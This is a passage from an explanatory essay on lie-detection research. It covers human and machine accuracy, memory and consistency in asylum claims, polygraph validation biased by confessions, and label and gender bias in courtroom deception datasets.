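Researchers have not settled the matter since. *What have we learned about cues to deception?* (Luke, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 50 researchers who had published on the subject about eight common cues. More than 80% agreed on only one point, that liars and truth-tellers do not differ in gaze aversion. Around 70% thought that liars give less detail, and around 70% thought that liars and truth-tellers do not differ in nervousness. Yet in the 2003 meta-analysis the two effects were almost the same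 size, 0.30 for detail and 0.27 for nervousness. The 2023 paper also cites earlier work in which the estimated effect of a cue tended to shrink the longer researchers studied it.

One prominent combination of cues has failed a new test. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied public appeals in real criminal cases, where some of the people pleading for help were the killers. They reported that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language such as "maybe" together predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that the findings did not hold when ten Brinke applied them to new cases. The lies were high-stakes and each cue came from a theory of deception, so trivial laboratory tasks or a blind search through data cannot easily explain the failure.

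### Why lying might show, and where

Theories of deception differ about what a machine should measure. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed the leakage theory in 1969. According to this theory, liars feel guilt, fear or shame and cannot fully hide these emotions. Ekman and Friesen argued that people control their faces best and their feet worst, so the feet should reveal more. If this is right, a sensitive camera might catch movements that people miss, especially when the stakes are high.

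The evidence for leakage is poor. Bond and DePaulo found that judges shown only the face, or only the body, could not tell lies from truths, although few studies had tested the body alone. Three quarters of the experts in the 2023 survey said that microexpressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal hidden emotion, had little or no scientific support as an explanation. Graham goes further in *Deception detection research*, calling the popular belief that liars leak easily visible signs empirically refuted. Human failure and expert opinion do not prove that a camera would find nothing. But better cameras would not fix a problem this theory shares with the polygraph, which is that truthful people can be frightened too and many liars are not.

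A second theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and monitor the listener, all while suppressing what really happened. A machine should then find longer hesitations and less detailed accounts, particularly if the interviewer makes the task harder. Experts rated this explanation highest in the survey, with 55% saying it had strong or robust support. The cue data only partly support it. Liars do give less detail, but the delay before they answer is almost unrelated to lying. A rehearsed lie may also take much less effort than a truthful answer in a second language.

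Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people believe what others tell them unless something prompts suspicion, which explains both truth bias and why accuracy changes with the number of lies. It also holds that some people seem honest and others don't, largely regardless of whether they are lying, and that lies come to light mainly through evidence, context and confession. Bond and DePaulo cite a study that fits this account, in which people describing how they had discovered lies rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Discovery had often taken days or months and involved physical evidence or other people.

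If Levine is right, a system that analyzes faces will find very little evidence of lying. Comparing statements with records might then be a better approach and reveal many false statements, though some would be honest mistakes.

### Making lies easier to detect

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who talked while others watched. An interviewer can also ask questions that liars and truth-tellers are likely to answer differently. Suppose police have footage of a suspect in a shop where a wallet went missing. If the interviewer shows the footage first, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. If the interviewer first asks what the suspect did that afternoon, a guilty suspect may leave out the shop and so give an account that conflicts with the footage. An innocent suspect has less reason to leave it out, though they might forget. Researchers call this technique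 the strategic use of evidence. Other interviewers ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, or ask for details that someone could check.

The lens model shows why this might achieve more than training people to spot existing cues. If interviewing could raise the first term from 0.36 to 0.80, the average in other fields, accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.47 even if judges did not improve. Hartwig and Bond also conclude that increasing the differences between liars and truth-tellers is more promising than teaching people which cues are valid. Bond and DePaulo's data modestly support this idea, since judges were slightly better at detecting unprepared lies than prepared ones. However, the 0.80 is hypothetical here, and the shop example works only because the police have the footage.

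Verschuere and colleagues tested a simpler approach, in which people judge a statement by a single cue. In two preregistered studies with 338 participants, some people judged the honesty of 64 written statements using any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed each statement was, or only how many of its details someone could verify. The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement, chose the cut-off that best separated lies from truths in one study, and applied it to the other. Unguided judgments were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 65% to 67% for classifications based on detail and 69% to 70% for those based on verifiability.

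In a later experiment, four interviewers questioned 44 people and scored each account for detail from 0 to 10. They judged an account truthful if it scored at least six. This rule correctly classified 21 of the 23 truthful people and 14 of the 21 liars, or 79% overall. In two further studies, accuracy was 59% and 66% when participants rated detail alone, compared with 54% and 59% when they used several cues including detail. When participants rated gaze aversion instead, their ratings of lies and truths differed much less, so the benefit came from choosing a good cue, not merely from using a single one.

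This is the best experimental evidence in this literature that ordinary people can learn to detect lies. It is also hard to reconcile with Hartwig and Bond's view that people already weigh cues about right, because changing what people paid attention to improved accuracy considerably. Detail may have been an unusually good cue in these statements, since relying on it would have given only 56% accuracy in the 2003 meta-analysis.

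The experiments leave that possibility open. The two preregistered studies used the same Dutch statements, so they tested the cut-off with new judges but not with new liars. Ratings of detail also separated lies from truths in a different set of German transcripts, which is reassuring, but the live test had only 44 people, so its 79% accuracy is compatible with a true accuracy of about 65% to 89%. A score of six out of ten for a student's alibi also has no obvious equivalent for a refugee's account of detention.

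### What a machine might find that people miss

The 54% figure is the accuracy of human judges, so it does not by itself limit what machines could achieve. The weakness of the cues is better evidence of a limit, because researchers often measured them with trained coders or instruments, without asking anyone to guess who was lying. This evidence is still incomplete, because researchers could only measure behaviours they had thought of.

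A machine might find a new sign of lying. One paper listed by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, proposes full-body motion, recorded by motion capture. Earlier studies of body movement relied on human judges or on particular gestures such as fidgeting. A full-body recording could contain patterns that both methods would miss, and so might small changes in the voice.

The other possibility is to combine many weak cues. Suppose a system measures 100 cues, each with a *d* of 0.10. If the cues are independent of one another, their combined *d* is √100 × 0.10 = 1.0, which gives an accuracy of 69%. But cues often overlap, as when a tense person fidgets, shifts posture and speaks in a higher voice. For *k* equally strong cues, with the same correlation *r* between every pair, the combined separation is

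*d* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

If *r* is 0.2, and each cue is scored so that a higher value points towards lying, the combined *d* for all 100 cues is 0.22. Accuracy falls to 54%, about the same as the average human judge's. Adding more cues of the same kind would hardly help.

Software must also learn from examples how much weight to give each cue. With many cues and few examples, it can overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in those examples and is less accurate on new people. Overfitting is one possible reason the 90% result for public appeals did not carry over. Text classifiers are sometimes reported to be highly accurate too, but they face the same risk.

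To show that a machine had found a real sign of lying, researchers would need to choose the signal and the scoring rule in advance, then test them on people who played no part in the development. At the usual significance threshold, the test would need about 200 people, half of them lying, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that is right 60% of the time from random guessing. For a system that is right 55% of the time, it would need nearly 800.

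The choice of truthful people matters as much as their number. They should be as anxious, as well rehearsed and as fluent in the language as the liars. If the liars are frightened and the truth-tellers are relaxed, a system that detects only fear will seem to detect lies. A complicated system should also do better than simply rating how detailed the same statements are, or there is little reason to use it. A separate team would then need to repeat the result, ideally with speakers who know what the system measures, since liars who learn that detail counts can add more of it.

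## Checking whether consistency, detail and plausibility indicate truth

A developer could score accounts for consistency, detail and plausibility, which adjudicators already look for, instead of trying to find signs of lying. Software can compare two interview transcripts much faster than an official can. But a contradiction, a lack of detail or an unlikely event is evidence of lying only if it is more common in false accounts than in true ones.

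The likelihood ratio for a feature is the share of false accounts that have it divided by the share of true accounts that have it. If 60% of invented accounts contain a contradiction and so do 60% of true ones, the ratio is 1, and finding a contradiction does not help an adjudicator tell whether an account is true. To estimate the ratio, an adjudicator has to know how often truthful people contradict themselves, which most people underestimate.

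### How people remember what happened to them

*Just Tell Us What Happened To You* (Herlihy, Jobson and Turner, 2012) reviews evidence that people rebuild an event each time they recall it, partly from traces of the event and partly from general knowledge of how such events usually go. Someone trying to say how long a holiday ten years ago lasted may start from the length of a typical holiday and adjust it using whatever they recall of that one. A year later they may recall something different and give a different answer, without lying either time. People may also "remember" events that never happened. In one experiment, researchers mixed invented events with real ones from diaries that participants had kept more than ten years earlier, and participants accepted 22% of the invented events as real.

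Memory for time is especially poor. In *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory*, Evans Cameron (2010) collects studies that compared people's answers with diaries, police files and other records. She deliberately leaves out the effects of trauma.

| What people tried to recall | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Dates of events in a diary they had kept for four months | Regularly wrong by up to three months |
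| Month of a murder they had witnessed four to five months earlier | 10 of 13 witnesses wrong |
| Date of a recent assault on them | 28% wrong |
| How often they had been ill in the past three months | About 65% accurate |
| How long those illnesses had lasted | 53% accurate |
| Order of photographs they had taken in one day, two months later | 36% in the right order |

The two illness figures come from the psychologists G. Cohen and R. Java. Their participants had two advantages that refugees usually lack. They had written down their own symptoms, and many suspected they would be tested.

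Repeated events are hard to tell apart because people remember the typical occasion and forget the individual ones. Patients who had seen a doctor at least three times in a year about a serious problem failed to recall 54% of the visits. A man arrested six times may therefore describe accurately what an arrest was like but confuse which beating happened during which arrest.

Violence also narrows attention. One witness to a shooting described the victim's wounds and position precisely but said he was wearing a T-shirt and a red and black plaid jacket, when he was wearing a dark blue sweater and a denim jacket. His clothes were peripheral to her even though she had been staring at his body. An interviewer who decides afterwards which details a claimant must have noticed can easily be wrong.

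### When refugees tell their story twice

Swedish migration officials most commonly relied on looking for contradictions between interviews, according to research cited by Herlihy and Turner (2015) in *Untested assumptions*. In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested this rule of thumb on 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees. These refugees had no reason to lie because they had come to Britain under a UN group programme and hadn't needed to tell a story to gain protection. Through an interpreter, each described one traumatic event and one ordinary event, answered 15 set questions about each, and rated every detail as central or peripheral. They answered the same questions again three to 32 weeks later.

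Everyone's account changed between interviews. The researchers counted the details that differed, including new ones, and divided by the number of details in the first interview. The average was 32%, and individuals ranged from 1% to 65%. New details raise the score even if they contradict nothing, so someone who repeated ten details perfectly and added three would score 30%. But some changes would look suspicious in an asylum file. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group, and later said that the police had beaten the group badly.

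Peripheral details changed more than central ones. Among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the number of changes also rose with the time between interviews (a correlation of 0.70), while the others showed no such pattern. If this pattern is real, long waits make the most traumatised applicants look the least truthful. But the evidence is weak. The researchers had not predicted the pattern, and the Bosnians, who were older on average, had waited 159 days compared with 29 for the Kosovans, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from other differences between the groups. A later study did not find the pattern, but it had only seven participants, too few to be likely to detect it.

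Accounts also change in larger samples, though not always for the same reason. Herlihy and colleagues describe a survey of 376 Bosnian refugees in 1996 and 1999, in which all but four changed their answers about which traumatic events they had experienced. In 1996, 115 of them said they had witnessed rape, but none said so in 1999. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, and the survey researchers discussed the wish to leave such things in the past and the difficulty of reporting rape. By contrast, a study of 49 community volunteers found that traumatic memories stayed more consistent than happy ones for several years, perhaps because these people had been able to talk through their experiences.

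None of these studies included liars, so they supply only half of the likelihood ratio. For the other half, Evans Cameron cites experiments by the psychologists Granhag and Strömwall in which true and false accounts were equally consistent over repeated interviews. Their explanation is that a liar tries to remember what he said last time, while a truthful person tries to remember what happened, and the two tasks are about equally hard. People also disagree about what counts as consistent. When 78 people judged one set of statements, they split evenly on whether the statements were consistent.

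If these experimental results applied to asylum interviews, the ratio would be close to 1. It might be higher, since someone who has to keep up an invented story for years, through an appeal, may contradict themselves more often than a volunteer in a laboratory. Even then, one inconsistent detail would not discredit the rest of the account. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* summarises research on eyewitnesses that has found only a weak relationship between a witness's consistency and accuracy.

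### Detail and late disclosure

Detail is a better-supported sign of truth, because truthful people give slightly more of it on average. But asylum claimants also differ in ways unrelated to honesty that affect how much detail they give.

Overgeneral memory can make a truthful account lack detail. Asked about a particular occasion, some people answer with a category ("they used to beat us") and cannot describe a particular beating. This is more common among people with depression or PTSD, possibly because staying general spares them the worst memories. Herlihy and Turner report that Graham, Herlihy and Brewin found the same in people seeking asylum. The problem is unlikely to be rare, since 31 of the 39 refugees in the 2002 study had scores that indicated probable depression. A system whose cut-off for detail was based on healthy students would flag many such people even if they were telling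 the truth.

Other claimants remember the details but do not disclose them. Professionals who work with asylum seekers told the Helen Bamber Foundation (2022), a British charity, that guilt, shame and distrust kept some people silent at first. Some feared that traffickers or the governments they had fled would find out what they said. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, also based on interviews with British professionals, some clients revealed traumatic events only after they had won permission to stay.

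An interview transcript may also lack detail because of how the official asked questions. *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* (Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner, 2023) describes a study of 27 people after their Home Office interviews. Those who dissociated more, meaning that they felt cut off from their surroundings, found it harder to disclose personal information. Ten people said they had wanted to tell their story but the interviewer had prevented them. In Finland, only 12.2% of 7,343 questions in asylum interviews were open.

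German courts count it against applicants if they add to their claim between the first interview and the hearing, which the courts call *Steigerung*. But people often remember more when they return to a subject. In one study that Evans Cameron cites, adults retold a childhood memory after two months, and roughly half of the second version was new. When researchers could check such additions, they mostly found them as accurate as the original account.

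Testing what a claimant knows about home does not solve the problem. The psychologist Van Veldhuizen and colleagues offered a reward to anyone who could persuade an interviewer that they had recently lived in the Dutch city of Tilburg. A third of the participants had. The others came from Maastricht, also in the Netherlands, or from Gothenburg in Sweden, and half of each group had 20 minutes to prepare online. The groups' answers to ten typical asylum questions differed only modestly. Evans Cameron describes a Canadian official who asked a woman what was on the back of a Somali five-shilling note but did not know, when her lawyer asked him, what was on the back of a Canadian five-dollar bill.

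### Plausibility and the behaviour of frightened people

Researchers who examined ten British appeal decisions found 117 assumptions about why people behave as they do. Herlihy and colleagues describe this work along with similar findings from Australia and Finland. Some of the assumptions agree with the science, but others do not. For example, one judge thought a woman would surely know when she was raped, but the surveys of assault victims suggest that many would get the date wrong.

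An Australian tribunal member did not accept that a claimant's husband and children had received threats, because they had kept living in the same house. To test that reasoning, someone would have to find out how many threatened families stay in their homes. Some have nowhere else to go, and people differ in how they judge danger. In 162 Canadian decisions where an adjudicator found a claimant's response to danger implausible, only one adjudicator mentioned psychological evidence, and dismissed it as irrelevant. In 22 of those decisions, the reasoning about the claimant's response took five sentences or fewer. The research shows that the adjudicators relied on beliefs they had not checked, though it doesn't establish that these claimants were truthful.

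Plausibility is also hard to judge when the events are unlikely. A British tribunal doubted a man who said he had torn himself from one guard's grip, dodged five more and vaulted a two-metre wall without anyone shooting. Most prisoners who try that probably fail, but those who fail never reach an asylum interview. The man may still have made it up, but lucky escapes must be more common among refugees than among prisoners. A model trained on what usually happens to prisoners would therefore underestimate how often refugees have escaped this way.

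### Interpreters and culture

The interpreter is usually the only person in the room who understands both languages, so mistakes are hard to catch. Baade and Gölz point out that such mistakes can make an account seem inconsistent or remove detail from it. In their example, an attack involves "long sticks" in one interview and "long knives" in the next, which looks like a contradiction but might be one mistranslated word. In Denmark, according to *How asylum seeker credibility is assessed by authorities* (2023), an interview can last up to eight hours, and the applicant can correct the caseworker's summary only at the end, as the interpreter reads it back.

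Even with perfect translation, people from different cultures may tell their stories differently. In the research that Herlihy and colleagues review, people from individualistic cultures tend to give long, specific accounts centred on themselves, while people from collectivistic cultures say more about other people and general routines. British students gave more specific memories than Chinese students, and in both groups those with more exposure to trauma gave fewer. Russian-English bilinguals told more self-focused stories in English than in Russian, so a detail score could change with the interview language even if the facts stayed the same. These findings are averages from mostly small groups, and they don't justify assuming that any particular claimant will be vague.

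### Two years or about three

*Encoding Care in Casework* (Nielsen, 2023) reproduces part of a 2019 decision by the Danish Refugee Appeals Board. A man had told the Swedish authorities that the Taliban held him for two years, but told the Danish authorities it was about three. The Board gave this discrepancy as one of its reasons for refusing him. The case comes from 50 decision summaries, 44 of them refusals, that researchers at the University of Copenhagen drew at random.

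He may have invented the detention and forgotten which figure he had used. He may also have exaggerated a real one. But there are several innocent explanations:

- The Taliban held him for about two and a half years, and he rounded down once and up once.
- He estimated the length afresh each time, as people generally do.
- They held him more than once, and he combined the periods in only one of the interviews.
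- An interpreter or note-taker made a mistake, in either country.
- The two authorities asked different questions, for example about one prison and about his whole time in captivity.

In *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, clinicians describe this kind of merging in a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo, who compressed several years of separate events into a few months.

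Suppose a judge initially thinks the detention is equally likely to be real or invented, and that 50% of people who invent a long detention would give figures this far apart, compared with 40% of those who truly experienced one. These percentages are made up, since no study cited here measured them, but the 53% accuracy for the length of recent illnesses suggests that the percentage for truthful people should not be small. The likelihood ratio is 50/40, or 1.25, so the probability of invention rises only from 50% to about 56%. The judge would learn more by asking the man about the gap between his figures, what season it was when the Taliban took him and when they let him go, or which family events he missed.

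The gap may not matter much to the outcome either, because two years in Taliban captivity is already serious persecution if it happened for a Convention reason.

Several small discrepancies can add up to substantial evidence if they are independent. Five independent discrepancies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, have a combined ratio of about 3.05, which would raise the probability of invention from 50% to about 75%. But discrepancies in one file are rarely independent. If a poor interpreter in Sweden caused all five, the other four add almost no evidence to the first. Someone who counts contradictions without asking what caused them will become far too confident that the account was invented.

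### Contradictions that do count

Some contradictions are much harder to explain by faulty memory than others. Evans Cameron describes a study in which researchers questioned American veterans of the 1991 Gulf War soon after they came home and again two years later. Of these veterans, 33% changed their answer about whether they had seen bizarrely disfigured bodies, but only 8.5% changed their answer about whether they had seen a close friend die. A contradiction about a central event is therefore better evidence of lying than a wrong date, but 8.5% is still too many for it to be proof.

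Nielsen's Danish cases include stronger examples. One applicant had earlier sought asylum in Norway on a completely different basis and could not explain why. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of people with invented claims would change their whole reason for fleeing and only 2% of genuine refugees would. The ratio is then 10, and the probability that the claim is invented rises from 50% to 91%. Another applicant said she had left Somalia in the summer of 2009, but fingerprint records placed her in Greece at the end of 2008. The records are good evidence that her account of her journey was false, but a lie about a route is much weaker evidence about why someone left.

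Baade and Gölz disagree with critics who would abandon credibility indicators altogether. They argue that trauma, culture or a bad interpreter can distort an account, but not every account is distorted, and an interviewer can often find out whether one has been. If dates are unreliable, the interviewer can ask whether something happened before or after a wedding. This is a fair point about a good interview, but it is less reassuring about actual decisions, since Baade and Gölz found that German courts too rarely considered such distortions.

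German courts assess accounts using content-based "reality criteria". These rest on psychologist Udo Undeutsch's hypothesis (the Undeutsch hypothesis) that accounts of real experience differ in content from invented ones. Someone who was there can add further detail from memory, without having to build the scene from general knowledge as someone inventing it must. Judges are supposed to weigh the criteria together, so a slight contradiction alone should not lead them to reject a claim.

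Some German courts call the hypothesis scientifically confirmed, but Baade and Gölz are more cautious. Research supports a general link between the criteria and truth, most clearly for detail, but assessments based on them were wrong about 30% of the time in some controlled experiments. Baade and Gölz object that the assessors in those experiments had only transcripts and could not ask questions. This is a reasonable defence of judges, but software that scores transcripts would have the same limitation. Even better interviewing may not expose a liar who describes a real experience and changes only the date, the place or the person responsible.

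The longer lists of criteria used in psychology count spontaneous corrections and admissions of poor memory as signs of truth. A claimant who says "no, wait, it was the second arrest" gains credit under these criteria, but a program that scores consistency by simply counting changes would mark her down.

### What a text model would measure

Suppose a developer trains a language model to find every contradiction between transcripts that a careful reader would find. The model would be a valid detector of differences between documents. Its score would rise when a claimant had lived through many similar events, given more interviews, or worked with a different interpreter each time, and it might rise with PTSD and long delays. It would probably also rise with some kinds of lying, but the developer would not know by how much. Comparing the model with human readers could not show this, because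 the readers would also be marking contradictions without knowing who had lied.

A model trained on past asylum decisions would learn to predict those decisions. *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) uses machine learning to analyse and predict Danish asylum outcomes, and notes that an adjudicator's subjective perception of credibility often influences them. A model trained on such outcomes could learn that refusal is more likely when an applicant says the Taliban held him for "two years" in one file and "about three" in another. It might predict the refusal correctly and still have no information about whether the Taliban ever held him.

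## Obtaining cases in which the truth is known

Researchers measure a lie detector's accuracy by running it on statements labelled "lie" or "truth" and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. This works only if the labels are correct, so validation depends on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied.

Wrong labels can make a system look worse than it is. Suppose a system is right about 80% of statements, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The system matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

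0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Wrong labels can also make a useless system look excellent if the system makes the same mistakes as whoever assigned them. Suppose the labeler calls every nervous speaker a liar and every calm speaker truthful, although the liars in the collection are no more nervous than the truth-tellers. Software that detects nervousness perfectly will score 100%, even though it cannot distinguish lies from truth. Collecting more statements would not expose the problem, because the new labels would contain the same mistake.

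### Where the labels come from

Researchers can be surest who is lying when they stage the event themselves. *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?* (2024) reviews such methods as a starting point for deception reasoning, a newer line of work. In one mock crime, participants could take money from an envelope or leave it there, and those who took it earned a reward if the interviewer didn't doubt them. Participants who took the money were lying if they denied it. But because participants chose whether to steal, the thieves may have been bolder to begin with, and a model could learn to detect boldness instead of lying. Assigning the roles at random would remove that problem.

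Telling people to lie is a cheaper way to obtain cases. *SVC 2025* (2025), which describes a deception-detection contest, includes a Miami University collection of 320 laboratory videos in which 80 people each responded to standard prompts for 45 seconds. Other researchers have asked people for true and false opinions about abortion. Researchers can't check what someone really thinks about abortion against a record, so the "true" and "false" labels are right only if participants followed the instructions. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, describes an experiment in which students learned ways to beat a polygraph and could earn double course credit for succeeding, yet more than 20% admitted they hadn't tried.

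The other sources of labels come from real life, where more is at stake but the truth is harder to establish.

| Source of labels | Strength | Main defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged events with a record | Researchers know what happened | Little is at stake |
| Instructed lying | Researchers decide who should lie | Little is at stake, and participants may not comply |
| Confessions | Guilty people know what they did | The test may have prompted the confession, and some confessions are false |
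| Court verdicts | A court has weighed the evidence | A verdict concerns guilt, not each statement |
| Human ratings | Anyone can rate any statement | Raters are often wrong |
| Past asylum decisions | They concern real claims | They record what adjudicators believed |
| Later outside proof | It need not depend on anyone's opinion of the speaker | It is scarce and covers only some facts |

Ratings are the easiest of these to rule out. In *Polygraph Examiners Unable To Discriminate* (2019), 83 polygraph examiners judged four true and four false confessions by imprisoned juveniles. They believed 61.8% of the true confessions and 52% of the false ones. A developer who used such judgments as labels would mislabel about 45% of a collection with equal numbers of true and false confessions.

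Researchers would ideally combine a known truth with high stakes, for example by randomly assigning people to lie in a real security interview. The National Research Council doubted this was possible, partly because people told to lie would be more likely to drop out. In its 2003 review of polygraph research, it found no field experiments on accuracy.

Some polygraph researchers think the stakes matter less than critics suppose. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, pooled 138 datasets and found that tests separated liars from truth-tellers somewhat better in the field than in the laboratory. If that is right, laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy. But nearly all the field studies relied on confessions to establish who had lied, which can raise measured accuracy even if the test works no better.

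### Confessions that follow from the test

Iacono describes how a case typically gets into a study of polygraph accuracy. The police have several suspects and little evidence, so they give polygraph tests until someone fails, then press that suspect to confess. If the suspect confesses, researchers can treat that person as guilty and the other suspects as innocent.

If an innocent person fails the test, he will usually not confess. If a guilty person passes, the police are unlikely to interrogate him. The test was wrong in both cases, but without a confession, neither case reaches the researchers.

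Suppose a polygraph is worthless, and everyone who takes it has a 50% chance of failing. The police use it in 400 cases, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and test the two in random order until one fails. On average:

- The guilty suspect fails in 150 cases.
- The innocent suspect fails in 150 cases.
- Both pass in 100 cases.

If a third of the guilty suspects who fail then confess, and nobody else does, researchers will have 50 confirmed cases. In all 50, the guilty suspect failed and the innocent suspect either passed or never took the test, so the worthless polygraph appears to be 100% accurate.

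Researchers usually have a second examiner rescore the charts without knowing anything about the case. This guards against bias in the scoring but not in the selection of cases. Iacono reports a reliability of 0.93 when examiners rescored 267 charts, so the second examiner will nearly always reach the same verdict as the first. The charts that misled the first examiner are mostly missing from the sample.

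Real suspects sometimes confess after passing, so the distortion is usually smaller than in that example. The National Research Council imagines 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail and 100 pass. If 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass confess, there are 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. The polygraph's sensitivity is 200/300, or 67%, but a study of only the 70 who confessed would put it at 60/70, or 86%.

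In general, if a test catches a share *s* of guilty suspects, and those who fail are *k* times as likely to confess as those who pass, the study will measure a sensitivity of

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

With *k* = 3, a test that catches only half of the guilty suspects would appear to catch 75%.

Confessions can also be false. In 1819, a Vermont court sentenced the brothers Stephen and Jesse Boorn to death for killing their brother-in-law, Russell Colvin. Both had confessed, and Stephen was due to hang when Colvin turned up alive in another state. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), which retells the case, reports that false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of DNA exonerations in the United States. This is a share of known wrongful convictions, so it does not show how many confessions are false. If an innocent person fails a polygraph and then falsely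 confesses under interrogation, a study that treats confessions as proof of guilt will count the polygraph result as a lie correctly detected.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimate?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2003) compared guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects caught by other means, using cases from a large US government programme. Polygraph scores and decisions did not differ between the groups. This is evidence against a large effect in that programme, but it doesn't remove the whole problem, because a failed test can also lead police to investigate someone more closely. Suspects caught by other means may therefore still be disproportionately those who failed.

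Honts and colleagues also point to two field studies that established guilt by comparing paired tests instead of relying on confessions. Those studies scored 0.72 and 0.80 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and the average for field studies was 0.71. If confessions had greatly inflated the average, these two studies should have scored lower. But there are only two, and critics dispute the method. Honts and colleagues themselves call the uniformity of methods in the field research a clear weakness.

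Iacono and the psychologist Christopher Patrick tried to avoid this problem in a study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They chose cases in which the polygraph had not led to a confession, then searched the files for later confessions that did not depend on the test. The polygraph had been right about only 57% of the suspects whom these confessions cleared. They could not estimate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed the test. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) concludes that the error rate is still unknown.

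### Courtroom videos and their labels

Footage of trials may avoid the problem of low stakes, because defendants have strong reasons to lie convincingly. The best-known collection has 121 clips, averaging 28 seconds, from trials, television crime programmes and the website of the Innocence Project, which seeks to free wrongly convicted people. Of these, 61 are labelled "deceptive" and 60 "truthful".

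In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues usually label clips of a defendant as deceptive if a court found the defendant guilty, and do the same for testimony in the defendant's favour. They label as truthful testimony that police investigations supported and statements by people whom courts had exonerated.

These labels treat a verdict on the crime as a verdict on what someone said. In one "deceptive" clip, a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance. He also says he phoned someone a few days later and told her he was married. The second statement could be true even if the first is a lie. A verdict can also be wrong, and the collection would then label an innocent defendant's honest denial as deceptive. Kassin and colleagues cite a registry of more than 3,600 US exonerations since 1989.

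Şen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know the truth of every clip, so they gave each person a single label based on the trial's outcome, which they assumed was correct. This fits the evidence better, but it leaves only 59 examples, 24 deceptive and 35 truthful.

The small number of speakers causes another problem. In *Deception Detection in Videos*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017) point out that one person's clips often all have the same label. If some of a woman's clips are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can learn to associate her face with "deceptive" and label the test clips correctly by recognising her. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues put all of each person's clips in either the training data or the test data. Their system still scored 0.877 out of 1.

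Even when a model is tested on speakers it has never seen, it can exploit a correlation between gender and the labels. Mambreyan reports in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection* that 64.5% of the 76 clips of women are labelled as lies, compared with 26.7% of the 45 clips of men. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would therefore match the labels for 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%.

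Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, tested how accurate a model could be using this pattern alone. They trained software to recognise a speaker's sex, then had it predict a lie for every woman and the truth for every man. With one set of movement features, it was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for software trained on the truth and lie labels. The software trained on those labels had a higher area under the curve (69.3% against 59.3%), so it may have learned something besides sex. But on a dataset without this bias, leading techniques did no better than chance.

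Luck can also produce a high score on so few clips. In *AI Lie Detection*, a Stanford student project, Ryan tried to reproduce a text model that had reportedly reached 83.78% accuracy on the courtroom transcripts, but the reproduction scored 50%. Its accuracy did not improve when the same speakers appeared in both training and test data, even though two speakers supply 33 of the 121 clips. This is weak evidence against the identity problem, because the reproduced model seems to have learned almost nothing.

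The accuracy of Ryan's simpler comparison model depended heavily on which clips were in the test. It averaged 52% but reached 75% on the best of five random divisions of the data. Before training, its accuracy ranged from 33% to 71% across ten divisions, each with about 24 test clips. A researcher who tried several divisions and reported only the best could publish a high accuracy for a model that had learned nothing.

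The courtroom clips remain in use. *SVC 2026* (2026), the next round of the contest, includes them among its four training datasets but tests systems on part of a separate collection, DOLOS. The full collection contains 1,675 clips from 213 people. Testing on separate data is a better design because memorising the courtroom speakers would not help in the test.

### Past asylum decisions

Asylum authorities have decided far more cases than any laboratory could stage, and their archives contain real claims with serious consequences. Those archives can support sound research into what adjudicators decided. For example, *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find the credibility assessments in written decisions, so that researchers could study many cases and look for bias.

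The RAB-Cred dataset contains 273 decisions by the Danish Refugee Appeals Board. Two refugee-law experts recorded whether the Board had assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether its assessment was positive or negative. They worked out their labelling rules together on 73 decisions, then labelled the other 200 independently and disagreed on four.

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

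κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experts agreed on 98% of the 200 decisions. Given how often each expert used each label, they would have agreed on about 37% by chance, so κ is (0.98 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or 0.97.

A κ of 0.97 is close to perfect agreement, but only about what the Board wrote. If the Board wrongly disbelieved a man whom the Taliban had held for two years, both experts should still label the decision "negative". κ could be 0.97 even if the Board had decided whom to believe by tossing a coin and then written clear reasons.

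A model that predicted the Board's findings perfectly would have the same limitation. If the Board were wrong about 20% of applicants, the model would be wrong about the same 20%, but its measured accuracy would be 100%.

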